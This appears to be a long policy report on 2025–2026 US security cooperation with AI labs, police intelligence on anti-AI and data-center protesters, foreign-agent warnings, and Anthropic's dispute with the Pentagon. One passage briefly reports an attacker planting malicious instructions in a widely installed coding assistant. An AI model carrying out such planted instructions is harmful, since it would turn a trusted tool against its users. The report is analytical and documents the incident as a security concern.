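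The agencies' deadline for the partnerships under section 4(c) was October 3, 2026. These partnerships are harder to track because NSPM-11 did not require the agencies to publish the agreements, report on them to Congress or count the people they helped to vet. It also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues. A lab's employees would therefore depend on the lab to tell them whether an agency had received their names.

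### Who collects what

The companies would do most of the collecting under these measures. The table shows what each measure involves, including those that labs can take without government help.

| Measure | Who collects what about whom | Authority | Who may reuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | The lab gathers applicants' and employees' work histories, references and contacts. An agency may check names against its own files. | For the lab, employment law and usually the person's consent. For agencies, existing powers; section 4(c) lets them assist but adds no new ones. | The lab and the agency. Section 4(c) sets no specific limits. |
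| Insider monitoring | The lab records logins, file transfers and messages on work systems by employees and contractors. | Company policy, within labor and wiretap law. Companies with clearances for secret work must run an insider-threat program. | The lab, and the FBI or a court if the lab reports a theft. |
| Threat sharing | Labs and agencies exchange internet addresses, malicious code and other technical details about suspected attackers. | The 2015 sharing act, for information that meets its definitions. | Other companies, and agencies such as the FBI and NSA for cybersecurity and certain serious crimes. |
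| Site protection | Guards, cameras and searches of social media gather information about visitors, neighbors and protesters. | Property and contract law for companies; ordinary police powers for officers. | The company, and any police department or fusion center that receives it. |
| Distillation detection | The lab examines customers' requests, payment details and connection records. | The lab's terms of service, within privacy law. | Other labs, cloud providers and authorities that receive indicators; agencies that obtain a legal order. |
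| Pre-release access | Agencies test an unreleased model and need little information about people. | Section 3(b) of Executive Order 14409 and agreements with the lab. | Agencies, under terms in the unpublished framework and the agreements. |

Each arrangement depends on the company's consent, but the information is usually about other people. A lab can agree to share records about a customer's account, and the customer may never know. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) advised AI developers to examine confidentiality, intellectual property and the permitted uses of anything they share with the government under the executive order. This advice is sensible for protecting a company's secrets, but a lab that followed it might still have no reason to negotiate what happens to its employees' names.

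Distillation detection could affect the most people, because it starts with the records of everyone who uses a model. Suppose the NSA learns that a Chinese company is using a certain reseller and tells a lab. The lab searches its records and finds 400 accounts connected to that reseller, 30 of which behave like automated copying. It could close those 30 accounts and send the agency only their technical details, or it could send everything about all 400. Both responses would count as cooperation against distillation, and the first would stop the attack just as well, but the agency might prefer the second because some of the other 370 accounts could belong to people it had not yet identified.

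Vetting reaches far fewer people but could harm each of them more, since it can end a career. Pre-release testing probably poses the least direct risk of surveillance, though it has attracted the most public argument. Its dangers lie more in what the government might demand in return for a smooth release.

### Critical infrastructure status

Several groups want the government to make AI the country's seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation published the most detailed argument for this, based on four tests that CISA has proposed for new sectors. The candidate must be a coherent group of assets with common functions, and disrupting it must severely damage security, the economy or public health. Existing rules must not already manage the risk, and the sector must benefit from the coordination that a designation brings.

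The report argues that AI passes all four. Many industries depend on models from a few companies, so one compromised model could spread a weakness to everything built on it. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into an Amazon coding assistant that developers had installed 964,000 times. Only a syntax error kept the instructions from running. The report also compares AI with space systems and biotechnology, which the government considered and rejected as new sectors in 2024. Agencies already regulated much of the space industry, and officials did not think the risks to biotechnology were distinctive enough. According to the report, AI has no comparable regulator and faces unusual threats such as distillation and the theft of weights.

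The proposed sector would include the labs, their weights, data centers, specialized chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. The report's coauthor Jessica Maksimov told CyberScoop that CISA was the best choice for the sector's lead agency because it already handles eight sectors. The government would identify the most important companies, set security standards and share intelligence assessments with the industry. The report also recommends that Congress direct CISA to create a task force that would audit the "physical, cyber, and personnel security" of data centers and work with companies on enforceable standards. An audit of personnel security could lead to much more vetting, but the report does not discuss how that would affect the people vetted.

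Former officials thought some form of designation was likely but doubted a new sector would solve the problem. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure at DHS, predicted a fight over which agency would lead and said the major labs might fit into an existing sector, such as information technology. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, warned against simply adding a seventeenth sector when the other 16 were "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning."

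Designation as critical infrastructure has less legal effect than its supporters or critics sometimes suggest. Presidential directives establish the sectors, and the partnerships within them are voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*. A designated company gets access to services that are often free, including help after an attack, security software and tailored warnings. It could also more easily argue that the security information it gives DHS is exempt from public records requests.

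Designation can bring one real obligation, because a 2022 law requires companies in critical infrastructure sectors to report serious cyberattacks to CISA once the agency completes the rules. CISA was still finalizing the rules in September 2026 (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

A designation does not authorize a wiretap, let the FBI open an investigation without its usual grounds or force a lab to hand over customer records. Those powers come from other laws and guidelines, which apply in the same way to critics of a water plant and critics of a chatbot. Naming a new sector also does not make trespassing at a data center a felony under state law, since states write their own lists of covered facilities. The 2015 sharing act already protects companies outside the recognized sectors.

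Boguslaw (2026) makes the opposing case in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, published in The American Prospect on November 20. The article cites unnamed sources who expect a designation to serve largely to increase surveillance of people who criticize AI, by having AI companies and federal law enforcement share more information about Americans. In an earlier article, Boguslaw writes that the labs would also see more government intelligence and could influence which people agencies regard as threats.

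The claim about the main purpose of designation is hard to accept on the evidence offered. Its sources are anonymous, and Americans for Responsible Innovation gives many reasons for designation that have nothing to do with protesters. The concern about influence is stronger. At Standing Rock, TigerSwan's description of the protests as an insurgency reached police through meetings and shared reports, without a new surveillance law. Recognition as a sector would give AI companies more such meetings and a better claim to officials' attention.

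AI companies already collect information they could share at those meetings. Anthropic's security managers said they used Samdesk, a monitoring service, to follow a protest in a city where an executive was traveling. It gave them an hour's warning that the organizers had moved the protest forward, and they took the executive to a hotel's service entrance by another route. Anthropic also told The Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" through a "person-of-interest process." One of its job postings listed activism, alongside terrorism and crime, as a subject for an intelligence specialist to investigate.

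Some of this is ordinary security, such as avoiding a crowd, which does not require keeping files on the people in it. Anthropic reported one man to the San Francisco police because he had told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights." He later told a newspaper that he had been joking, but a company that ignored such a message would be taking a serious risk. Anthropic then refused to show the police the messages, which protected the user's privacy but left officers with little evidence for judging the threat. The job posting is more troubling, because activism is lawful and should not be listed with terrorism. In all these cases Anthropic acted without a critical infrastructure designation, so refusing one would not end the practice.

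Britain took a narrower step in September 2024, when it designated data centers as critical national infrastructure, the same status as energy and water systems. The government promised a team of officials to watch for threats, priority help from the National Cyber Security Centre and better coordination with emergency services. The designation covered the buildings and the data they hold, not AI models or the staff who train them.

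The British designation did not itself impose security duties or change the law on protest. In November 2025 the government introduced a separate bill to make large data centers manage their risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 law makes it a crime to interfere with "key national infrastructure," but that law has its own list, which did not include data centers when Parliament passed it. Ministers can add to the list by regulation, and an industry with critical status would be an obvious candidate.

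In the United States, AI still had no sector of its own when the Prospect article appeared. CISA has been paying less attention to sectors and more to individual companies and systems. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, has said the agency is concentrating on the "crown jewels" whose loss would do the most damage, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. CyberScoop reported that Andersen argued relationships should determine which agency works with an industry. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) reports that by November CISA had picked about 100 vital companies for talks about their security.

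In July 2026, DHS introduced ANCHOR-CI, a new system for working with companies that replaced arrangements the administration had scrapped the year before. According to Hayden, it lets CISA's director call meetings at short notice and add individual companies to existing sectors. The director could therefore bring an AI lab into the system without the presidential decision that both sides have been arguing about.

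## Intelligence reports on opponents of AI and data centers, 2025–2026

A police intelligence office was reporting on opponents of data centers by December 2025, six months before President Trump issued directives offering AI labs help with their security, so the directives did not start this surveillance. Police have defended it as a way to spot threats early, and in 2026 politicians also accused China of being behind the opposition.

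### Attacks and threats

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, setting fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, a man went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down, according to Fortune (2026). Police arrested a 20-year-old there. Court documents describe his writings about AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction." Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder*, 2026).

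The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Semafor's *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI* (2026) reports that Altman also connected the attack to public anxiety about AI, but called that anxiety justified. Fear of extinction is a poor way to identify attackers, because many AI researchers and some leaders of AI labs share it.

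In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside after it received information that a man formerly associated with the activist group Stop AI wanted to hurt them. The same year, Anthropic reported the Claude user who claimed to have a rifle. More alarmingly, the American Security Project reported homemade explosives at American sites.

Officials may know of more incidents that they have not made public. Even so, violent people are a small part of the opposition. Data Center Watch, which tracks the opposition, had counted 142 groups in 24 states by March 2025. If each had only 50 members, that would be 7,100 people, and ten attackers among them would be about one in 700. The man accused of attacking Altman's home also wrote about extinction, while people who live near a proposed data center usually talk about electricity bills and water.

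### What NSPM-7 directs

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) on September 25, 2025, two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The memorandum concerns domestic terrorism and organized political violence, and does not mention AI or data centers. It directs the Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which are FBI-led teams of federal, state and local officers, to investigate political violence and intimidation, as well as the organizations and donors behind them.

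The memorandum directs investigators toward violence and intimidation, but it lists anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism and anti-Christianity among the common threads in this violence. The list suggests which opinions investigators should treat as warning signs. In May 2026, WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* described it as an instruction to target anyone who holds such beliefs, which goes further than the text. Attorney General Levi's 1976 guidelines required agents to point to something a person had done before opening a full investigation.

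NSPM-7 also tells the task forces to look for foreign ties. They are to pursue charges of money laundering and violations of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 law that requires people who do political work for foreign interests to register with the Justice Department. According to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026), the task forces could target nonprofits, Americans living abroad, and Americans with close ties to foreign governments, citizens, foundations or "influence networks," if they support domestic terrorism.

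The law firm Venable (2025) quoted language covering those who fund, create or support groups whose activities "support or encourage domestic terrorism." It advised nonprofits, their donors and their leaders to consider themselves on notice, although the memorandum named no specific targets. For example, a European foundation might fund a group that opposes data centers, and someone on the group's mailing list might later set fire to a transformer. An investigator who believed that the group had encouraged the fire could also examine the foundation's other grants. "Encourage" is loose enough that the investigator might not need evidence that anyone in the group knew about the plan.

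### The Delaware Valley alert

The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center is a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department. Its analysts apparently produced an alert about data centers on December 4, 2025, and sent it to other agencies through the national network of fusion centers. The Intercept published the alert the following June in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026).

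The analysts concluded that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers with physical or cyber attacks. The FBI uses "domestic violent extremist" to mean someone in the United States who uses or threatens violence for a political or social cause without direction from a foreign group. The alert took up about three pages of a 13-page bulletin, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could...* (2026).

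The analysts based their conclusion on online news articles, a journal article and "DHS open-source information reports," which DHS staff write from public material. They did not list an informant, a police investigation or a complaint from a company. If a DHS analyst writes up an angry post, Philadelphia cites the DHS report and a third office cites Philadelphia, a reader may think that three agencies have independently found a threat when all three are relying on the same post.

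Some of the posts deserved attention. Users of a "Philadelphia-based anti-capitalist blog" and other sites had discussed how to disrupt data centers, and someone had written about visiting one with explosives. Police would want to know whether that writer was serious. Other examples were much weaker, including a Facebook meme and references to a revolt against thinking machines in the science fiction novel *Dune*.

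The analysts acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans to target" any data center near Philadelphia. They had "medium confidence" in their assessment, which in intelligence work usually means that the information is plausible but not confirmed well enough for higher confidence. Yet they predicted that extremists "will likely escalate their targeting," which implies that targeting had already begun, although the evidence consisted of people talking about it.

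Most troublingly, the alert called "disruptive First Amendment activity" an indicator of risk from violent extremists, according to Sledge and Biddle. In intelligence work, an indicator is something analysts watch for because it may mean an attack is becoming more likely. The analysts also warned that three planned data centers nearby could become targets of future protests, and expected that opposition might involve vandalism, protests or "more disruptive First Amendment activity."

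The Philadelphia analysts grouped disruption with attacks, much as the naval intelligence officer listed labor disputes alongside enemy activity in 1918. A crowd at a gate can delay construction, and police may need to send officers to manage it, but that is not terrorism. Most people who chant at a county meeting will never commit arson. If analysts treat protest as an indicator of violence, they can mistake the growth of a peaceful movement for a rising threat of violence.

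Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesperson, declined to discuss the alert or say whether the monitoring had continued. He told the Inquirer that the center routinely studies public information to find threats to buildings, businesses and events, and that its reports are "not to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct." Philadelphia police have previously spoken openly about searching social media for signs of looting, illegal car meetups and gun violence.

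Gripp's distinction would be more convincing if the analysts had kept to it. They could have described the posts about fire and explosives, said they knew of no specific plan, and asked other departments about similar threats. That would have given officers everything useful in the alert without telling them to watch protests. The analysts did not identify the people behind the posts, which makes the alert less intrusive than a file on named residents.

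In 2010 Governor Ed Rendell apologized for a similar mistake by Pennsylvania's homeland security office, which had paid a private company for reports on activist groups, including opponents of fracking for natural gas. Despite that apology, Philadelphia's fusion center later wrote about protests against another industry.

### Reports on "anti-tech" extremism

On May 26, 2026, WIRED described more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from DHS, the FBI and fusion centers. The magazine concluded that agencies across the country were starting to monitor people they regarded as anti-technology extremists. The reports cover several subjects, so the page count does not show how much officials had written about AI.

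In one report, analysts at the New York Police Department's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau predicted that a "chaotic atmosphere" caused by AI over the next five years might lead to large protests that turn into unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity." WIRED did not find the term "anti-tech violent extremism" in any public DHS or FBI guide to domestic extremism.

A city police department can reasonably plan for the possibility that AI will put many people out of work and some of them will riot. The new label is harder to defend because it could cover someone who fears human extinction, a laid-off illustrator, an environmentalist and an anarchist, who may share only a dislike of AI. "Subversion" was a similarly vague category in the files that the Church Committee examined. A vague category also makes the problem seem bigger, because an analyst can count threats from all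 of these people together.

The New York analysts also discussed the Zizians, a small group with extreme ideas about the dangers of AI. Three of its members face murder charges. The analysts warned that "paranoid views regarding AI" might spread after the group's trial, and described the belief that people must make a godlike AI obey human morality or face the consequences. WIRED notes that less extreme versions of this fear are common among AI safety researchers and within the labs. The killings attributed to the group did not target AI companies or data centers.

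A fusion center in western Pennsylvania listed foreign states, criminal groups, "homegrown violent extremists" and "environmental extremists" as possible attackers of data centers. All of them might want to attack one, but the list is of little use to a security manager because it groups a foreign intelligence service that might spend years getting into a network with a lone vandal who might cut through a fence. The grouping can also make local environmentalists seem more dangerous than they are.

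The reports also affect people who are only curious about a data center. Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026) notes that the suspicious activities mentioned in the documents include monitoring AI data centers. Someone planning an attack would probably visit first, so a guard has reason to notice a person who keeps photographing the locks. But residents also photograph generators to check whether a company is following its permits, and reporters take pictures for their articles. A federal agent could question any of them about their photographs, as happened to James Prigoff.

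### The claim that China is behind the opposition

In early June 2026, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked FBI Director Kash Patel and the White House for a briefing on foreign campaigns to block American data centers. On June 10, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department for a full investigation. Cotton (2026) wrote that a network "led by the Chinese Communist Party" was trying to manipulate American opinion about data centers.

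Cotton's main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American technology entrepreneur who lives in Shanghai and funds left-wing nonprofits. Klippenstein (2026) reports in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* that Cotton accused these groups of producing content against American AI infrastructure for years, with the Chinese government as their "ultimate paymaster." A homeland security official had told Klippenstein the year before that Singham was under scrutiny because of NSPM-7.

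Officials should investigate if they have evidence that China is secretly paying for a political campaign. China would probably benefit if the United States built fewer data centers, but that is weak evidence that China caused the opposition to them. A nonprofit can publish articles that suit Beijing without taking orders from it, and a resident can object to a higher electricity bill without having read those articles. Cotton himself wrote that Americans "certainly have valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources.

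On September 14, President Trump wrote, "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," and added that only China was happy about it. He also warned "Treasonists" and "Traitors." In another post, he called people who say that AI will destroy the world or that data centers are bad for a neighborhood "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause."

Two days after the first of these posts, the Justice Department issued a notice about acting for foreign powers. In the notice, as Klippenstein quotes it, the department warned citizens and noncitizens that they could face "criminal liability" if they "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power" without notifying the government. The warning applied to "any public activity," including "public demonstrations." The notice did not name any protests, and Klippenstein inferred the connection to AI mainly from its timing and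 the president's posts. The notice could also have been about protests over war or foreign policy.

Sharing a goal with a foreign government does not make someone its agent. FARA covers people who do political or certain other work at a foreign principal's request or under its direction or control. Another federal law makes it a crime to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without first notifying the Attorney General. If a Chinese official paid a consultant to organize rallies against a data center and dictated what the signs should say, the consultant would probably have to register. A retired teacher who came to one of the rallies because the data center was noisy would not, even if the official welcomed her attendance.

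But the teacher may not know this, and a warning that mentions public demonstrations could persuade her to stay home. A small nonprofit with a foreign donor would have more to worry about, since it might have to hire a lawyer to find out whether the law applied to it. Either could happen even if prosecutors never brought a case.

The notice also followed a change in the department's approach to FARA. In February 2025 the Attorney General had said that the department would bring criminal FARA charges only in cases resembling traditional espionage, according to Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach*. That September, NSPM-7 directed prosecutors' attention back to the law, and the department's advisory opinions began to narrow some exemptions from registration. But Mayer Brown found that most public enforcement in 2025 continued cases that had started under the previous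 administration.

Politicians had used the same law against people working on AI policy before data centers became a national issue. In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz complained to the Justice Department that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit, was trying to influence American policy without registering, according to the legal alert *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024). The complaint concerned Europeans, which suggests that suspicion of foreign influence does not depend on China's involvement.

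Suspected foreign influence was also the reason given for putting antiwar protesters on the NSA's watch list. A claim about China could again lead officials to apply the looser rules for foreign intelligence.

### What Anthropic's security staff collect

In September 2026 Boguslaw reported that Anthropic was building "an extensive monitoring system" to track activists and described its methods as "pre-crime." Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) repeated the claim and compared the approach to a dystopian novel in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

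The evidence is more modest than Boguslaw's term "pre-crime" suggests. It consists mainly of the job posting that listed activism as a subject to investigate, the podcast in which security managers described avoiding a protest, and Anthropic's reports to police. In the podcast, an Anthropic security manager said the goal was to move from reacting to information toward "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement and management." Almost any security office would rather prevent an attack than respond to one, so this statement does not show whether Anthropic is following people who have made no threats.

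Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* (Ulaş, 2026), a short article on a Turkish culture site, states that the company rejects the allegations, but neither American report includes a denial. In July, Anthropic had told The Wall Street Journal that its "person-of-interest process" helped it to "catch escalation patterns early," which is the closest it has come to an explanation. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic's security staff had already been tracking several people involved in incidents that the company reported to police.

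That could mean the tracking works, since staff had noticed these people before the incidents. But Anthropic also decides whom to report, and its staff may be more likely to report someone who already has a file. To judge the process, an outsider would need to know how many people are tracked, what they did to be added and how many ever became dangerous. It would also help to know whether someone can be added just for organizing a protest.

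Anthropic told police that the man with the supposed rifle "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic," but he was never arrested or charged. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for the company because it could face significant liability if it ignored a threat and someone was hurt. He also warned that as AI companies become more unpopular, they will feel pressure to report too many people, including some whom police should not be investigating.

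If Anthropic fails to report a killer, people may die and the company may be sued. If it reports someone who was joking, most of the harm falls on that person, who may have to explain a chatbot conversation to the police. This gives Anthropic a reason to report when in doubt, and the FBI agents whom the Church Committee studied had a similar reason to keep cases open. Better rules could, for instance, limit reports to specific threats and require the company to delete its file if an investigation finds nothing.

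### How far officials have gone

Having a post included in a police bulletin affects its writer much less than being prosecuted, and articles about the surveillance of AI critics do not always distinguish between the two. There is less public evidence for each successive stage from bulletin to prosecution.

| Stage | What has come to light | What has not |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Philadelphia analysts read blogs and social media posts about data centers. Anthropic's security staff follow protests near executives and people they consider threatening. | How many people the police or AI labs have tracked |
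| Circulation | The Philadelphia alert went to agencies around the country. DHS, the FBI and fusion centers produced the documents that WIRED obtained. | What officers who read the reports did with them |
| Investigation | Police and the FBI investigated the attack on Altman's home. Members of Congress requested a foreign-influence investigation, and an unnamed official said Singham was under scrutiny. | An investigation of a local group simply for opposing a data center |
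| Prosecution | Prosecutors charged the man accused of attacking Altman's home. | A foreign-agent prosecution over opposition to data centers. Cotton complained in June that there had been none against the network he described. |

Investigations are often secret, so the gap in the third row does not rule out investigations of local groups. COINTELPRO ran for 15 years before the public learned of it. But the evidence for monitoring and circulation is much stronger than the evidence that officials have investigated or prosecuted people for criticizing AI.

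The FBI maintains that it investigates violence and other crimes, not opinions. Its rules forbid agents to open an investigation solely because of speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. Because of the word "solely," an agent who finds the comment "burn them all down" under a post about data centers can cite the possible threat as the reason for looking into the writer, and then read everything else that person has written about AI.

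There is a good case for threat reporting that is limited to specific threats. A bulletin can warn a small-town police chief about homemade bombs at another site, and does little harm if it names nobody. Reporting might also help police connect two threats from the same person that looked harmless separately. And a few committed people can do serious damage even when thousands of others protest peacefully, as the sabotage of the Dakota Access Pipeline showed.

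The attack on Altman's home is a weaker argument for watching the wider movement. It happened four months after the Philadelphia alert, on the other side of the country, and police caught the suspect at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly gone to make another threat. Guards and a quick police response were more useful than a list of people afraid of AI would have been. If he had announced his plan beforehand, a report of that specific threat might have helped.

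### Whether protecting AI explains the surveillance

A broader campaign against dissent explains the federal government's actions better than AI security does. NSPM-7 came before the attack on Altman's home and the June directives, and it applies to political movements that have nothing to do with technology. In 2025, as part of an investigation of "anarchist violent extremist actors," the FBI and New York police monitored a Signal chat in which volunteers arranged to observe immigration courts, according to documents that WIRED cites. In May 2026 the White House published a counterterrorism strategy that named left-wing extremists as one of its three main priorities.

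This explanation is less convincing for the Philadelphia alert. NSPM-7 may have influenced the alert, which came ten weeks later and drew attention to an anti-capitalist blog. But fusion centers had issued similar warnings about Black Lives Matter protesters and pipeline opponents years earlier. Their analysts are supposed to look for emerging threats, and data centers had become controversial, so the analysts might well have written the same alert without federal encouragement.

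Still, protecting AI was more than a pretext. The analysts had actual projects to write about, since companies were planning three data centers near Philadelphia, and some of the posts mentioned explosives. The White House and its allies also believe the United States is in a race with China to build AI, so they have a strategic as well as a political reason to dislike opposition to data centers. At Anthropic, the need for protection is probably the main explanation, because its executives have faced threats and its staff follow protests near them.

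The Philadelphia analysts did not list any AI company among their sources, and there is no public evidence that a lab asked for the alert. Closer cooperation between labs and the government could lead labs to supply information for such alerts or request them. If a lab's security staff reported activists outside its offices to a fusion center, the analysts there might already regard disruptive protest as a sign of violent extremism.

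## Government leverage over AI labs, 2025–2026

An AI lab that wants to refuse an official request, such as one for information for a police alert, has to consider what it could lose. Xerox needed the government's permission to export its products when it agreed in 1989 not to publish a cryptography paper. AI labs now need more from the government than Xerox did, and in 2026 Anthropic faced consequences for refusing a government request.

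### What officials can withdraw

The most obvious thing a lab can lose is a government contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also had a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting the company for it, and only the Pentagon can issue a replacement.

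Help with security can create a less visible dependence. Suppose an agency starts sending a lab classified warnings about a hacking group. The lab hires engineers with clearances to read them, builds its defenses around them and stops paying for some of the private intelligence it used before. Two years later, the lab would struggle without the warnings but has no right to keep receiving them. The agency could punish the lab by withholding warnings and claiming it had nothing to report.

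In June 2026, NSPM-11 offered AI labs warnings and checks on their job applicants. A contractor normally gets notice and a chance to respond before the government bars it from federal work, but a lab has no similar procedure, under NSPM-11 or otherwise, if the warnings stop or an agency becomes slow to do the checks.

The government also depends on the labs. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the United States as a major customer for technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from." An official who cuts off a leading lab may therefore hurt their own agency.

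### The Qwest claim

The telegraph companies in SHAMROCK cooperated, so their experience does not show what would have happened if they had refused the NSA. Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, said he refused an NSA request that he considered illegal. According to his court filings, the agency made the request at a meeting in February 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks. He claimed that the agency then denied Qwest secret contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

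Nacchio made this claim while defending himself against charges of insider trading. Prosecutors said he had sold stock because he knew that Qwest would miss its financial targets. He wanted to argue that he had expected secret government contracts to make up the shortfall. The trial judge excluded most of the classified evidence, and a jury convicted him on 19 counts in April 2007. An appeals panel ordered a new trial over a separate issue involving an expert witness, but the full court reinstated the conviction in 2009.

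No court decided whether the NSA had retaliated against Qwest, because that was not the issue in the criminal case. Nacchio had an obvious motive to blame the agency, and Qwest could have lost the work for ordinary reasons. But if he was telling the truth, the public would have had little chance of confirming it, since the request and the contracts were secret.

### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is much better documented. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for these agencies allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, which it did not allow ordinary customers. The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and strike it by itself.

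In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI had made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address." For example, an agency might lawfully hold records on a million people but have enough analysts to study only a few hundred. A model could study all of them, and terms allowing "all lawful uses" would not prevent it.

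The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested in December that officials call the company for permission when they needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court record does not show what worried the executive, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

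Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but stressed the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know in advance whether a tool will work. That is a good reason to switch to a different model, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do, but a weaker reason to call Anthropic a danger to national security.

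### The ultimatum and the designations

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without its restrictions. These threats were in tension, because the government would be calling Anthropic a security risk while forcing it to supply Claude.

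Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his announcement would have forced a cloud company that served both the military and Anthropic to choose between them.

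Federal agencies began cutting ties with Anthropic within hours. The federal personnel office blocked Claude, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with the company. The following week, the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. Most of these agencies had no part in the dispute over surveillance and weapons. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers also raised concerns with the company.

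On March 3 Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws. Anthropic received the notices on March 4. That same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. According to Lawfare, Congress passed the older law after a foreign intelligence service used an infected USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks. The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, gives similar powers to the heads of other agencies too.

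| | 2011 law (section 3252) | 2018 law (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the company | The law does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless there is an urgent security need |
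| Alternatives | The Secretary must find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and explain why to Congress | The agency head must find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available |
| Court that heard the challenge | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Won on August 27 | Lost on September 25 |

### The California ruling

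Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She also reviewed Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic, which went far beyond the designation.

On the First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without those statements. Government lawyers argued that it would have, because the problem was Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term.

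Lin did not believe this explanation. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric," and Michael, in his memorandum supporting the designation, complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Anthropic had worked under the same two restrictions for years while the Pentagon praised it and gave it clearances. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public.

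The memorandum's technical argument also failed. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model after delivering it, and the government did not rebut this. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also tested each new version before using it. In court, the government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Any software supplier could do that, so the argument depended on the government's distrust of Anthropic in particular.

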